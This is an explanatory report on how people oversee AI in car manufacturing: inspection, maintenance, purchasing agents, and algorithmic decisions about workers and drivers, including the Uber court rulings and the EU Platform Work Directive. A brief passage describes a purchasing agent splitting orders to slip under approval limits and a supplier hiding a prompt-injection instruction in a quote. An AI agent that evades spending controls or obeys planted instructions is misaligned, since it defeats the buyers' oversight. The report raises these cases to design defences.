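Ford uses ordinary smartphones as cameras on its assembly lines. Its Mobile AI Vision System checks hose and electrical connections, among other things, and alerts the operator to correct a fault before the part moves on. Ford told Fortune (2026) that the system runs in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras. WardsAuto (2026) reports that Ford and IBM, which developed the technology together, said at a 2026 conference that it had carried out 150 million inspections.

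These figures come from the company and count inspections, not defects caught or missed. Outside evidence on Ford's quality is mixed. Ford issued 153 recalls in 2025, covering almost 13 million vehicles, but came third in the latest J.D. Power survey of initial quality, WhichCar reports. Neither result isolates the effect of the cameras. Many recalls involve older cars or design faults that no assembly-line camera could find. A consumer advocate quoted in *Ford has spent 18 months trying to fix quality problem* (LaReau, 2025) also linked the number of recalls to pressure from the US road-safety agency.

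Ford has also rehired veteran engineers, and says that AI works alongside deep technical expertise. The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* (2026) classes the episode as an AI incident, but it is an entry in a monitor that draws on press articles. Nobody appears to have published an investigation of what the software got wrong.

Ford now takes engines apart every day at its North American plants, where it used to carry out quarterly inspections. WhichCar (2026) reports that Ford does this alongside AI monitoring at its Essex engine plant in Canada. These engines have already passed the earlier checks, so taking them apart can reveal defects that both the cameras and the operators missed.

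At BMW's plant in Regensburg, a car leaves the line every 57 seconds, about 1,400 a day, and trained specialists examine each one before it leaves the plant. BMW Group's *Artificial intelligence as a quality booster* (2025) describes a pilot project in which AI draws up a list of checks for each car from its equipment and production data. The specialists see the checks in order in a smartphone app.

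Specialists still judge the car, but the software selects which parts they check. If it leaves the door seals off the list, an inspector may never examine them, much as the inspector at the camera station never sees a bracket that has passed. BMW says the tool makes inspection more efficient and reliable, but gives no error rates. BMW could test the lists by fully inspecting a few randomly chosen cars every day and counting the defects that the shorter list would have missed.

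Audi developed its weld inspection with two Fraunhofer research institutes and the German Association for Quality, because no independent body had issued standards or certificates for such AI. Their involvement provides some outside scrutiny but does not replace published test results. Audi's comparison with the old method is also unclear, because the company describes the earlier ultrasound checks as random yet says that staff checked about 5,000 welds per vehicle, nearly all of them.

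### Predictive maintenance leaves time to check

Predictive maintenance software estimates when a machine will fail, usually from signs such as vibration or temperature. If it reports that a bearing in a welding robot will probably fail within a month, a technician has days to decide what to do. She can also get information that the software does not have, for example by listening to the bearing or measuring its temperature with a separate instrument. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check an AI system's output in this way, with other sensors or their own senses.

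The agencies work through a fictional case in which an AI system should predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The operator wants 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. It also requires that false alarms be rare and that alarms give staff enough context to act on them. The only risk listed in the case is that staff replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be worse, especially if the plant has cancelled its regular inspections because it trusts the software. The plant should probably keep those inspections for machines that could injure someone when they break.

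Mistakes in predicting machine failures are easier to discover than mistakes in weld inspection. If the system misses a failure, the machine breaks down. If it gives a false alarm, the technician can examine the removed bearing for wear. A plant that records the condition of every part it replaces will know within a year or so how many of the warnings were justified.

All this applies while the software only advises. The agencies recommend putting its suggestions through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes, so that the engineer who normally approves new maintenance schedules also approves those suggested by AI.

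### Machine control is often too fast for a person

In Audi's body shop in Neckarsulm, software controllers coordinate 100 robots and other devices with millisecond precision, according to Assembly Magazine. These controllers need not use AI, but their speed shows why it is difficult for a person to intervene in time. If a robot arm moves at two metres per second and an operator needs one second to notice a wrong movement and press a button, the arm will have travelled two metres by then.

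CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish between AI that gives recommendations and AI that directly influences control, and warn that problems with the second kind can escalate before operators notice. They advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a human in the loop, and say that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, almost certainly should not make safety decisions for such equipment. Their guidance is voluntary and addresses critical infrastructure such as water treatment, but car plants use many of the same kinds of controllers.

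Keeping a person in the loop is realistic when AI proposes a new control program, because an engineer can read and test it before it runs. Reviewing each small correction to a weld or a robot's path is impractical, so people can only set limits beforehand and decide when the system must alert someone.

Suppose an AI system adjusts the welding current. Engineers could let it choose any value from 8,000 to 10,000 amperes and have a conventional controller block anything outside that range. They could also have it call a technician after 20 consecutive welds above 9,800 amperes. The technician could then act while the welds are still good, and the call would reveal worn electrodes that the software was compensating for. This rule is close to the agencies' advice to use safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to create points where a person can intervene.

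Limiting the AI's commands is not enough to protect people, because the software or the robot may fail in a way the engineers did not foresee. A separate system must therefore be able to stop the machine. One example is a light curtain, a row of light beams across the entrance to a robot cell. When someone walks through the beams, the curtain stops the robot, whatever the AI has commanded.

The AI that controls the robot arm and the system that protects people from it must not share parts that could fail. If the AI sends the arm the wrong way on one day in 1,000 and the light curtain is out of order on one day in 10,000, both faults occur on the same day about once in 10 million days, but only if they are independent. If the AI's camera is also used to detect people in the cell, a dirty lens can cause the wrong movement and disable the protection at once.

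Silverline's inspection cell has this kind of separation. AI finds the defects, and planning software steers the arm around obstacles, but a separate safety controller handles the emergency stop and can halt all motion. The robot also has a speed limit because people work close to it. An operator can press the emergency button, as machinery law generally requires, but the cell does not rely on the operator's reaction alone.

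An independent stop protects people from the machine but does not protect customers from bad welds. If the AI chooses a current that is within its limits but wrong for a new grade of steel, a light curtain will not react, and the robot will run safely but produce weak brackets until an inspector tests some of the parts that passed.

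## How is oversight carried out in forecasting, ordering and purchasing?

Planners and buyers usually have hours or days to check an automated order, far longer than the time available to check a robot's movement. They often have information that is missing from the software, such as a customer's plans. Yet field studies have found that planners' changes frequently worsen good forecasts and orders, so a company has to decide which forecasts and orders planners should change.

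### From forecast to purchase order

Planning software starts with a forecast, which it calculates from past sales and any delivery schedules customers have sent. It then works out how much to buy. For the seat-frame supplier's steel, the calculation might be:

order = forecast use + buffer stock − steel in the warehouse − steel on its way

If the supplier expects to use 500 tonnes next month, wants a buffer of 100, and has 60 tonnes in the warehouse and 40 on the way, the software proposes an order of 500 tonnes.

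An exception rule, such as the 10 per cent cap on changes to steel orders, then determines whether a planner sees the proposal. The planning software company Anaplan offers such rules for purchase, transfer and production orders. A planner who receives a proposal can accept or override it. The last step is the purchase order, which commits the company to pay once the mill accepts it.

The planner can override either the forecast or the order. Suppose the carmaker tells her that a new model will start a month early. If she raises the forecast, the software recalculates the orders for steel, bolts and paint. If she increases only the steel order, the supplier may end up with enough steel but too few bolts.

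### When do planners improve a forecast?

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with the actual outcomes. In three of the companies, planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts worse. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

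*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, describes how the companies worked. Three made medicines, food or household products, and the fourth was a retailer. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales met to review the software's forecasts, using information such as promotional plans, stock figures and weather forecasts. The manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 per cent of their forecasts, and the retailer changed 8 per cent in one product group and 14 per cent in another.

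The table gives the average gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales, after the researchers removed the most extreme cases.

| Companies | What staff did | Software's error | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Raised the forecast | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers | Lowered the forecast | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer | Raised the forecast | 32.1% | 64.9% |
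| Retailer | Lowered the forecast | 40.9% | 28.5% |

These averages make raised forecasts look somewhat worse than they were, because a forecast can be at most 100 per cent too low but can be too high by any amount. At the manufacturers, the median error of raised forecasts fell from 20.2 to 17.6 per cent, so a minority of wildly optimistic forecasts caused most of the loss of accuracy. At the retailer, however, the median error doubled.

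Fildes and colleagues attribute the pattern to optimism. Someone who has planned a promotion is likely to expect it to work. Small increases were the least reliable. When the retailer's staff raised a forecast by less than the median amount, sales exceeded the software's original figure only 36 per cent of the time, so the staff chose the right direction less often than they would have by chance.

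People also tend to see patterns in random ups and downs. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which participants kept changing forecasts even though the screen showed that this reduced accuracy and cost them money. Feedback on past results may therefore not be enough to stop needless changes. A company could instead require planners to name a specific event, such as a promotion or a plant closure, before they change a forecast.

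It could also let planners make their changes and have software correct them afterwards. If a planner typically adds 20 per cent when sales rise by only 10 per cent, the software would learn to halve her increases. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (van Hove, 2024) reports that Brau and colleagues found this kind of correction more accurate than plain adjustment in the laboratory and in most field cases. But a planner who finds out about the correction might start doubling her increases to offset it.

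### Two experiments with car parts

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured how overrides affected profit at a retailer of replacement car parts, because a more accurate forecast is not always more profitable. An error of ten units on a part that earns €2 costs less than an error of two units on a part that earns €50.

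The retailer's software used local car registrations, weather and each part's sales history to recommend which poorly selling parts to remove from particular stores. The buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations and kept the parts. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a 12-month trial, covering more than 30,000 products, that tested whether the buyers were right. The retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random.

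The overrides reduced profit by 5.77 per cent overall but raised it by more than 23 per cent for new products. The losses came from established and declining products, which made up most of the range.

Kushwaha and Kesavan think the buyers did well on new products because the software had no sales history to work from, while the buyers could get information from manufacturers such as Bosch, whom they talk to regularly. These manufacturers learn early which parts are failing because dealerships order parts directly from them to replace those that fail under warranty. The retailer could have kept most of the benefit by accepting overrides only for new products.

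*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a newer experiment with 24 buyers and 17,476 parts at a car-parts chain. This time the buyers changed the demand forecast, and the algorithm then calculated how much to stock. The buyers' changes raised profit by 4.92 per cent compared with full automation.

According to the appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, about 97 per cent of the net gain from the buyers' changes came from the fifth of parts that had earned the most in the previous year. For some low-earning parts, the changes reduced profit. Yet the buyers changed the forecast for about four in five established parts, whether they earned a lot or a little. On these figures, the chain would have gained about 10 per cent more from its buyers' work if they had not changed the forecasts for the lower-earning half of the range.

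The appendix also sets out when a buyer's change makes a forecast more accurate. Each change adds some variation of its own, so it has to offset the algorithm's errors by more than that. If ε is the algorithm's error and η is the buyer's change, the variance of the new error is:

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The last term is negative when buyers tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The buyers' changes reduce the variance only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η).

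Suppose every forecast is 10 units too high or too low and the buyer moves each one by 10. Moving a forecast the right way eliminates the error, but moving it the wrong way doubles the error to 20 and raises its square from 100 to 400. She therefore has to be right more than three-quarters of the time to reduce the average squared error, so knowing slightly more than the algorithm is not enough. At the car-parts chain, the buyers' changes added 2,361 to the variance but offset 4,130, so on average they knew enough to reduce the error.

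The two experiments may have produced different results because the buyers intervened at different points. When a buyer changes the forecast, she adds what she has heard about demand, and the algorithm still calculates the balance between the cost of stock and the cost of lost sales, which she has to judge herself if she overrules the final decision. The trials also differed in other ways, so a company would have to test both kinds of override on the same products to be sure that the point of intervention matters.

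### Which orders does a planner need to see?

Planners at some companies read every proposed order and change very few. Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025), in *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning*, studied four years of purchasing orders at a large maker of materials handling equipment, a category that includes forklifts. According to Imdahl's slides on an earlier version of the work, planners adjusted 3.5 per cent of recommendations. Some of those changes made the order worse.

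The researchers trained software to predict which recommended orders a planner would improve. Only those go to the planner, and the rest go out automatically. Their method automated about 84 per cent of recommendations and kept three times more of the planners' improvements than automating orders at random.

If planners received a random 16 per cent of orders, about 16 per cent of their improvements would be kept. The method keeps about three times as many, or 48 per cent, so it probably still loses about half. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the lost improvements were worth and what else the planners could do with their time. The researchers also worked from past orders, when planners saw everything, and people who see only the difficult sixth might behave differently.

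Automating orders also removes information the software needs to keep learning, because nobody finds out whether a planner would have improved an order that went out automatically. If a new supplier starts delivering late, for example, planners might begin ordering earlier, but the software could not learn this from orders they never review. Imdahl and colleagues therefore include the value of learning when they set the threshold for automation, so planners review some orders that would probably have been fine without them. In the researchers' data, the predictions stayed accurate over time.

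An exception rule also has to cover the timing of an order. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a talk about a field experiment, describes store managers who constantly postponed orders that the software recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. A rule that compares only quantities would not flag a 500-tonne steel order that a planner sent a week late.

### Do the findings hold for newer AI?

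These studies tested statistical forecasts and conventional ordering software, not the language models behind today's AI agents. The few newer results suggest that people can still contribute, though perhaps for a shorter time.

In one arrangement tested in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants saw a language model's recommendation before deciding how much stock to order. On average, their orders were better than the recommendations, partly because they noticed when deliveries had been lost. The model sometimes detected these losses, but at other times it followed a conventional formula that still counted the lost deliveries as stock on its way and so recommended ordering too little.

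In the steel calculation, a lost delivery of 40 tonnes would have the same effect. Until somebody wrote the delivery off, the software would count 40 tonnes of steel that the supplier did not have. A planner can discover the loss by calling the mill.

Participants also ordered less than the model in summer and more as demand rose towards autumn. The researchers conclude that people and language models improve orders through the same kind of reasoning. If so, people's advantage could shrink as the models get better at it. Calling the mill would still be useful because it provides information that is not in the data.

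People may also react differently to software when they know it is AI. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarises two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 field observations at a multinational retailer. Managers reacted more strongly to mistakes by AI than by traditional systems, and made larger changes when the AI performed poorly. A planner might therefore overcorrect for months after one bad forecast, even if someone has already fixed the cause.

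### Screening suppliers for risk

Buyers also need to know whether a supplier is about to run out of money, has had a fire, or is mistreating its workers. A carmaker has thousands of direct suppliers, so nobody can follow the news about all of them. Risk-screening software scans news reports and other data, matches them to suppliers and alerts staff to possible problems.

The Volkswagen Group began using software from the Austrian company Prewave around 2020. The software searches news and social media in many languages for signs of problems such as pollution, corruption or labour abuses at suppliers to Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche. Staff follow up the alerts, so the software's role is only advisory. The group does not appear to have published how many problems the software misses or how many of its alerts are false.

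Even good software would produce many false alerts. Suppose a carmaker has 5,000 suppliers and 50 of them have a serious problem this year. If the software flags 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, staff receive about 288 alerts, of which 248 are false. At three hours per alert, checking them all takes about 860 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person.

Many false alerts have simple causes. The software may confuse two companies with similar names, or treat five reprints of one article as five separate reports. An employee can usually sort this out quickly, but should record the result so that the next reprint does not trigger another check. The handling of unchecked alerts matters more. If they automatically lower a supplier's score, an innocent company can lose orders without anyone having decided to drop it, like the seat-frame supplier with the wrong delivery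 dates.

Staff never hear about the ten suppliers the software missed. Some problems never reach the news, especially where there are few local journalists or where reporting on factories is dangerous. A carmaker therefore needs other sources, such as factory audits and complaint lines for workers.

Random audits would find few of the missed suppliers. If the carmaker audited 100 of the 4,712 suppliers without an alert, it would have about a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. It could do better by auditing suppliers in places with little press coverage. If five of the ten are among 300 such suppliers, auditing 100 of those 300 would give it about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one.

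Staff still have to decide how to respond to an accurate alert. After a fire at a supplier's plant, a buyer may need to find replacement parts within hours. A report of unpaid wages needs an investigation first, because workers could lose their jobs as well as their back pay if the buyer cancelled the contract at once.

### How far do companies trust AI agents to buy?

An AI agent can carry out most of a purchase itself, from requesting and comparing suppliers' quotes to negotiating and placing the order. Walmart, for example, has used software from Pactum to negotiate terms with suppliers by chat, within limits that its staff set. This is mostly human-in-command oversight.

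Many companies are reluctant to hand whole processes over to AI. PwC's *Turning AI ambition into end-to-end reinvention* (2026) surveyed 767 operations and supply chain leaders at US companies. Of these, 37 per cent said they were comfortable assigning end-to-end processes to AI agents, and only 27 per cent had fully embedded an AI strategy across their business units.

However, companies can use agents for part of a process without being comfortable with full automation. Among consumer goods and retail companies, 65 per cent said they already used agents both in forecasting and in purchasing. PwC gives no separate figures for carmakers. The closest group is probably industrial products, where 90 per cent said they were implementing a company-wide AI strategy, but only 20 per cent had fully embedded it.

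Respondents probably described their companies somewhat too favourably, since 85 per cent also said their company was ahead of most competitors in digital transformation. The survey did not measure how the agents performed or how often a person reviewed their decisions.

PwC, which sells consulting services, advises companies to start with the data they have and improve it as they go. This seems reasonable for a forecast that a planner reads before acting, but it is riskier for an agent that places orders, because a missing week of data can lead to a purchase before anyone notices. In the survey, 87 per cent of respondents said that poor data quality had held back their digital projects.

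### Limits on what an agent can do

The law firm Foley & Lardner, in the National Law Review, divides AI systems into three tiers by how much they do on their own.

- **Advisory:** the software makes a recommendation and a person decides. The firm considers ordinary testing and periodic review sufficient.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the software recommends an action and a person approves it. The company should also test the system away from live operations and check regularly for drift.
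- **Fully autonomous:** the software decides and acts. The company then needs continuous monitoring, an emergency shutdown, complete records, and other software to watch the agent.

The tiers help a company decide how much work to put into controls, but it still has to choose the controls. The most obvious control for a purchasing agent is a spending limit. If a buyer must approve only orders above €10,000, the agent could still place 30 orders of €9,500 each and spend €285,000 without approval.

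An agent whose task is to obtain parts quickly may split orders because it finds that small ones go through faster, without any intention to deceive. Employees sometimes split orders to avoid approval too, but an agent can do it hundreds of times in a day.

The remedy is to limit total spending as well as the size of each order. With a limit of €50,000 per supplier per week, the agent could place five orders of €9,500, and the sixth would go to a buyer. But it could still place five such orders with each of ten suppliers and spend €475,000. The company also needs a limit on the agent's spending across all suppliers, and if it runs several agents, they should share one budget. A tight limit will sometimes hold up legitimate orders, for example when production increases, so a buyer has to be available to raise it.

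A list of permitted suppliers prevents the agent from buying from a company nobody has checked. People should control the list and any changes to suppliers' bank details. These controls also limit the damage if someone manipulates the agent. For example, a supplier could hide an instruction in a quote to ignore cheaper bids, which is called prompt injection. The purchasing system should therefore enforce the list and the spending limits, so that they apply even if the agent has been manipulated.

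An agent that negotiates needs limits on other terms as well as price. It might accept a three-year commitment to get a good price per tonne, or offer to pay in advance. The company can give it a range for each term it may discuss and require a buyer to approve anything else. The company should also tell suppliers whether the agent's messages are binding offers.

A cancellation window lets people correct an order after the agent sends it, but only if someone is at work before it closes. If the agent sends an order on a Friday evening and the mill allows 48 hours for changes, the window closes on Sunday evening. The company could have the agent hold orders over the weekend or negotiate a window that counts only working days.

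Evidence on how people oversee agents comes mainly from other fields. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at one technology company. The developers set limits in advance, planned work together with the agent, watched it while it ran and reviewed the results. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A buyer could make the same mistake by assuming an order is right because it is within every limit.

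### Tracing the steel order through the controls

Foley & Lardner gives the example of a tier-one supplier whose agent cuts steel orders because of a flawed demand signal. This closely resembles the seat-frame case, in which a missing week in the carmaker's schedule reduced the order from 500 tonnes to 375, below the contract minimum of 450. Each control would have affected that order differently.

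| Control | Effect on the order for 375 tonnes |
|---|---|
| Testing on old data with a week removed | Reveals the fault before the agent buys anything |
| Blocking orders when data are missing | Stops the order until someone reloads the schedule |
| Minimum order of 450 tonnes | Prevents the contract dispute, but leaves the supplier 50 tonnes short |
| Buyer's approval for changes above 10 per cent | Gives the buyer a chance to restore the order |
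| Spending limit | None, because the smaller order costs less |
| List of permitted suppliers | None, because the mill is on it |
| Two-day cancellation window | Prevents the loss if someone notices in time |
| Records of the decision | Help prevent a repeat next month |
| Emergency shutdown | Stops later orders, but does not restore this one |

This loss comes from an agent spending too little, although companies worry about overspending. If steel costs €800 a tonne, the agent has cut the bill from €400,000 to €300,000, which looks like a saving on a budget report. An agent that buys essential materials therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

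The 10 per cent rule can also miss a large cut made in small steps. If the agent revises the order every day and the rule compares each version with the previous day's, the agent can cut the order from 500 to 450 tonnes, then to 405, then to 364.5. No single change exceeds 10 per cent, yet after three days the order is smaller than the 375 tonnes that the rule was meant to catch. The supplier should measure every change against a fixed figure, such as the last order a buyer confirmed.

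Under the semi-autonomous tier, the buyer could still approve a mistaken order for 375 tonnes if she saw only the agent's forecast, because the order would match it. She needs to see the carmaker's schedule next to the order, with the empty week marked. The advisory tier has the same weakness, because a buyer who writes the order herself but trusts the forecast would also order 375 tonnes.

The records are useful only if they include a copy of the data the agent used. Suppose a record contains only a link to the schedule, and the missing week loads correctly the next morning. Anyone who follows the link after that will see a complete schedule and won't know why the agent cut the order. Foley & Lardner also recommends recording overrides. If three planners have corrected the same customer's figures in a month, someone should check the connection to that customer's system.

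The National Law Review article on car plants adds that companies should retest a system before important updates to the model. The supplier could keep a set of difficult cases for these tests, including the missing week, a lost delivery and a schedule that arrives twice.

Stopping the agent can leave the plant short of steel. If the supplier shuts the agent down the day before the mill's deadline and nobody takes over, next month's order could be zero, which is worse than 375 tonnes. The shutdown procedure should therefore cut off the agent's access to the purchasing system, give a named buyer a list of all open orders, and keep the last confirmed order of 500 tonnes in place until she has checked it.

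## How is oversight carried out when the decision concerns a worker or driver?

When software misjudges workers or drivers, they often know what went wrong before any manager does. Oversight therefore depends partly on whether the company hears from them. European and Californian lawmakers have recently given some workers and drivers a right to an explanation, a review or at least a notice, but most of these rights are only starting to apply.

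### Where managers enter the process

In 2025 the OECD published a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about algorithmic management, meaning software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In the United States, 90 per cent of the firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan. Managers often said the tools improved their decisions, but 28 per cent worried that accountability was unclear and 27 per cent that they could not easily follow the software's logic. These are managers' opinions, and the survey did not measure how many errors they caught.

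Managers are least involved in individual decisions when software assigns tasks. Uber's matching system collects passengers' requests for a few seconds, then pairs them with nearby drivers all at once. Nobody could approve each trip, so people set the rules beforehand and review the results afterwards. The rules still matter to drivers, because the system can cut their income by sending them fewer trips, even if it never suspends them.

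Software can also measure the pace of work. The Japanese parts maker Denso has used video software from the start-up Drishti at its plant in Battle Creek, Michigan, to time the steps of manual assembly. If one worker takes 50 seconds over a 40-second step, a supervisor has to find out why. The worker may need training, or the parts rack may be too far away. A manager who sees only the average time might blame the worker for a delay caused by the rack.

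In 2019 The Verge published a letter from Amazon's lawyer about how the company had dismissed around 300 workers at a Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in about a year. According to the letter, Amazon's system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon said that supervisors could override the process and denied that it dismissed people automatically. Both accounts can be true if supervisors could stop a termination but did not have to approve it. The supervisor would then be a human on the loop, even if the dismissal letter carried a manager's name.

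Recruiters may never see the job applicants that software rejects. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool that gave applicants one to five stars. The tool was trained on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Recruiters had looked at the ratings but had not relied on them alone. Such oversight protects a two-star applicant only if someone opens the application. A recruiter who reads only the 50 best-rated of 500 applications will miss good applicants with low ratings, just as an inspector who checks only rejected brackets will miss defective ones that were accepted. She could also read 20 low-rated applications chosen at random to see whether the software is missing good people.

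Closing a driver's account is slower and rarer than assigning a trip, so a person has time to examine the case. Uber said its employees examined these cases, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether their review was enough.

### Fraud software and a team in Kraków

A group of London drivers, backed by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, sued Uber and its competitor Ola in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. In March 2021 the district court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as the first time a Dutch court had recognised such a right. In the case about Uber account closures, however, the district court accepted that Uber's staff had been involved. The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal largely sided with them in three rulings.

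According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the ruling on closed driver accounts, software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Uber said two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Its internal protocols required them to examine other facts as well as the software's output to confirm or rule out fraud. Four drivers received messages saying Uber had permanently closed their accounts, and three of the messages gave no details of what the driver had supposedly done.

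The court held that the decisions about those three drivers were based solely on automated processing and that Uber had infringed Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the same case, reports that Uber had not shown that the work of its risk team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had blocked an account temporarily, spoken to the driver, and only then decided whether to close it.

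The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, and he did not dispute this, so the court considered it plausible that a person had really intervened.

The ruling depended on the evidence Uber provided. Its employees may have examined the three other cases carefully, but Uber did not demonstrate that they had, and having two reviewers did not make up for the missing evidence. A record of what each reviewer had checked, and of the cases in which reviewers had rejected the software's flags, would have been much better evidence than a protocol that required them to check.

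An interview lets the driver supply facts that are missing from the data. For example, if a driver's phone loses its signal in a tunnel, the app might record a detour he never took, and the software might treat the extra distance as fraud. Two reviewers looking at the same map would both see the detour, but the driver can tell them about the tunnel. Holding an interview doesn't guarantee a real review, however, because the employee may have already made up their mind.

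### What the drivers won, and what followed

The court granted the three drivers' request for information. It ordered Uber to give them the personal data behind the company's decisions, so that they could check whether the data were accurate and lawfully used, and to tell them about the automated decision-making.

The other two rulings covered systems that affect drivers every day. One concerned how Uber matches drivers with passengers and sets fares. The other concerned Ola's "fraud probability score", "earning profile" and allocation of trips, according to WageIndicator. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a legal commentary on all three rulings, that the companies had to disclose the factors in a decision and how much weight each carried at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons.

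Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets, and Uber added that people could use the information to evade its fraud checks. The court replied that secrecy could not justify withholding everything, since the companies could give partial information. For the driver in the tunnel, that could mean the date of the trip and the suspected detour, without the exact distance that triggers an alert. In February 2025 the CJEU took a similar approach in an Austrian credit-scoring case. It held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that a regulator or court must weigh any claim to secrecy.

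In the Amsterdam rulings, the court also held that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions with serious effects. The driver whom Uber had interviewed therefore had no right to learn how the software had picked him out, although its selection may have led to the interview. Metikoš criticises this reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated.

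Uber did not comply in time. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties in a case involving two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The €584,000 equals 146 days of delay at that daily rate.

The Dutch privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €10 million in December 2023. Its *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) finds that Uber gave drivers the notes explaining their data only in English, which made them of little use to drivers who could not read it, and did not answer drivers' requests in an easily accessible form.

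Another case, a collective claim against Uber, concerns more than information. The foundation WIE International argues that automatically setting drivers' pay for each trip and allocating trips breaches the ban in Article 22 itself. If the courts agree, Uber could not comply by having someone review each fare, because there are far too many. It would have to show that an exception applies, such as the one based on the drivers' contract, and give drivers a way to contest the results.

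### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers platforms that organise work through apps or websites, including ride-hailing and delivery, but not ordinary factories and warehouses. It has a human-in-the-loop rule, which requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate someone's account, or any other decision that harms them as much.

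The directive also requires a platform to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions, and they must have the competence, training and authority to override the software. The platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. At least every two years, it must evaluate, with workers' representatives, how automated decisions affect the people who work through it. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or that decisions have infringed people's rights, it must act, and if necessary change the system or stop using it.

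If a platform suspends the driver from the tunnel on a Monday, it must give him written reasons by that day. He can ask a named contact person to explain the decision, and he can request a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. But if he earns €100 a day, he loses €1,000 over ten working days, so a platform that always takes the full two weeks could still do a good deal of damage.

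These rights apply whether software takes a decision or only supports it. The driver whom Uber interviewed would therefore have had a right to reasons under the directive, even though a person made the decision. The rules on automated systems also cover self-employed people, but those who count as business users under the EU's 2019 platform regulation must use that regulation's complaint procedure instead of the directive's right to explanation and review.

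The directive does not say how long a person must spend on a case. If a platform had one employee approve 300 suspensions in a day, a court could follow the Amsterdam ruling and ask what the employee did and whether anyone spoke to the driver.

### Four states met the deadline

EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that about ten others had finished consultations or published drafts, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already complied with parts of the directive.

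By the end of September, Germany had not published a draft law transposing the EU Platform Work Directive. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that the Bundesrat, the chamber representing the federal states, passed a resolution asking the government for a bill.

A directive requires governments to pass laws, and until the 23 other countries do so, drivers there generally cannot enforce it against a private company. A driver in Berlin can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, but must then argue that the decision was solely automated, an argument the directive was supposed to make unnecessary.

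The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the CJEU, which can fine them. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a statement published two days before the deadline, cites the €34 million fine the court imposed on Germany in 2025 for its delay in protecting whistle-blowers.

A late law may also be weaker than a country's existing rules. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, quoted by Europinione, sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the directive to reduce protection in other sectors. The published Czech draft does contain the directive's central protection, a presumption that platform workers are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expects its main provisions to apply from January 2027.

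The EU has no equivalent law for factory and warehouse employees yet. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose one on algorithmic management for all workers. The Commission does not have to follow the request, but it planned to propose a Quality Jobs Act at the end of 2026. It consulted employers and unions on whether the act should cover algorithmic management. Even if the Commission proposed a law promptly, it would take years to apply in factories. The deadline for putting the Platform Work Directive into national law came five years after the directive was proposed, and most governments missed it.

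### What California's law demands of the reviewer

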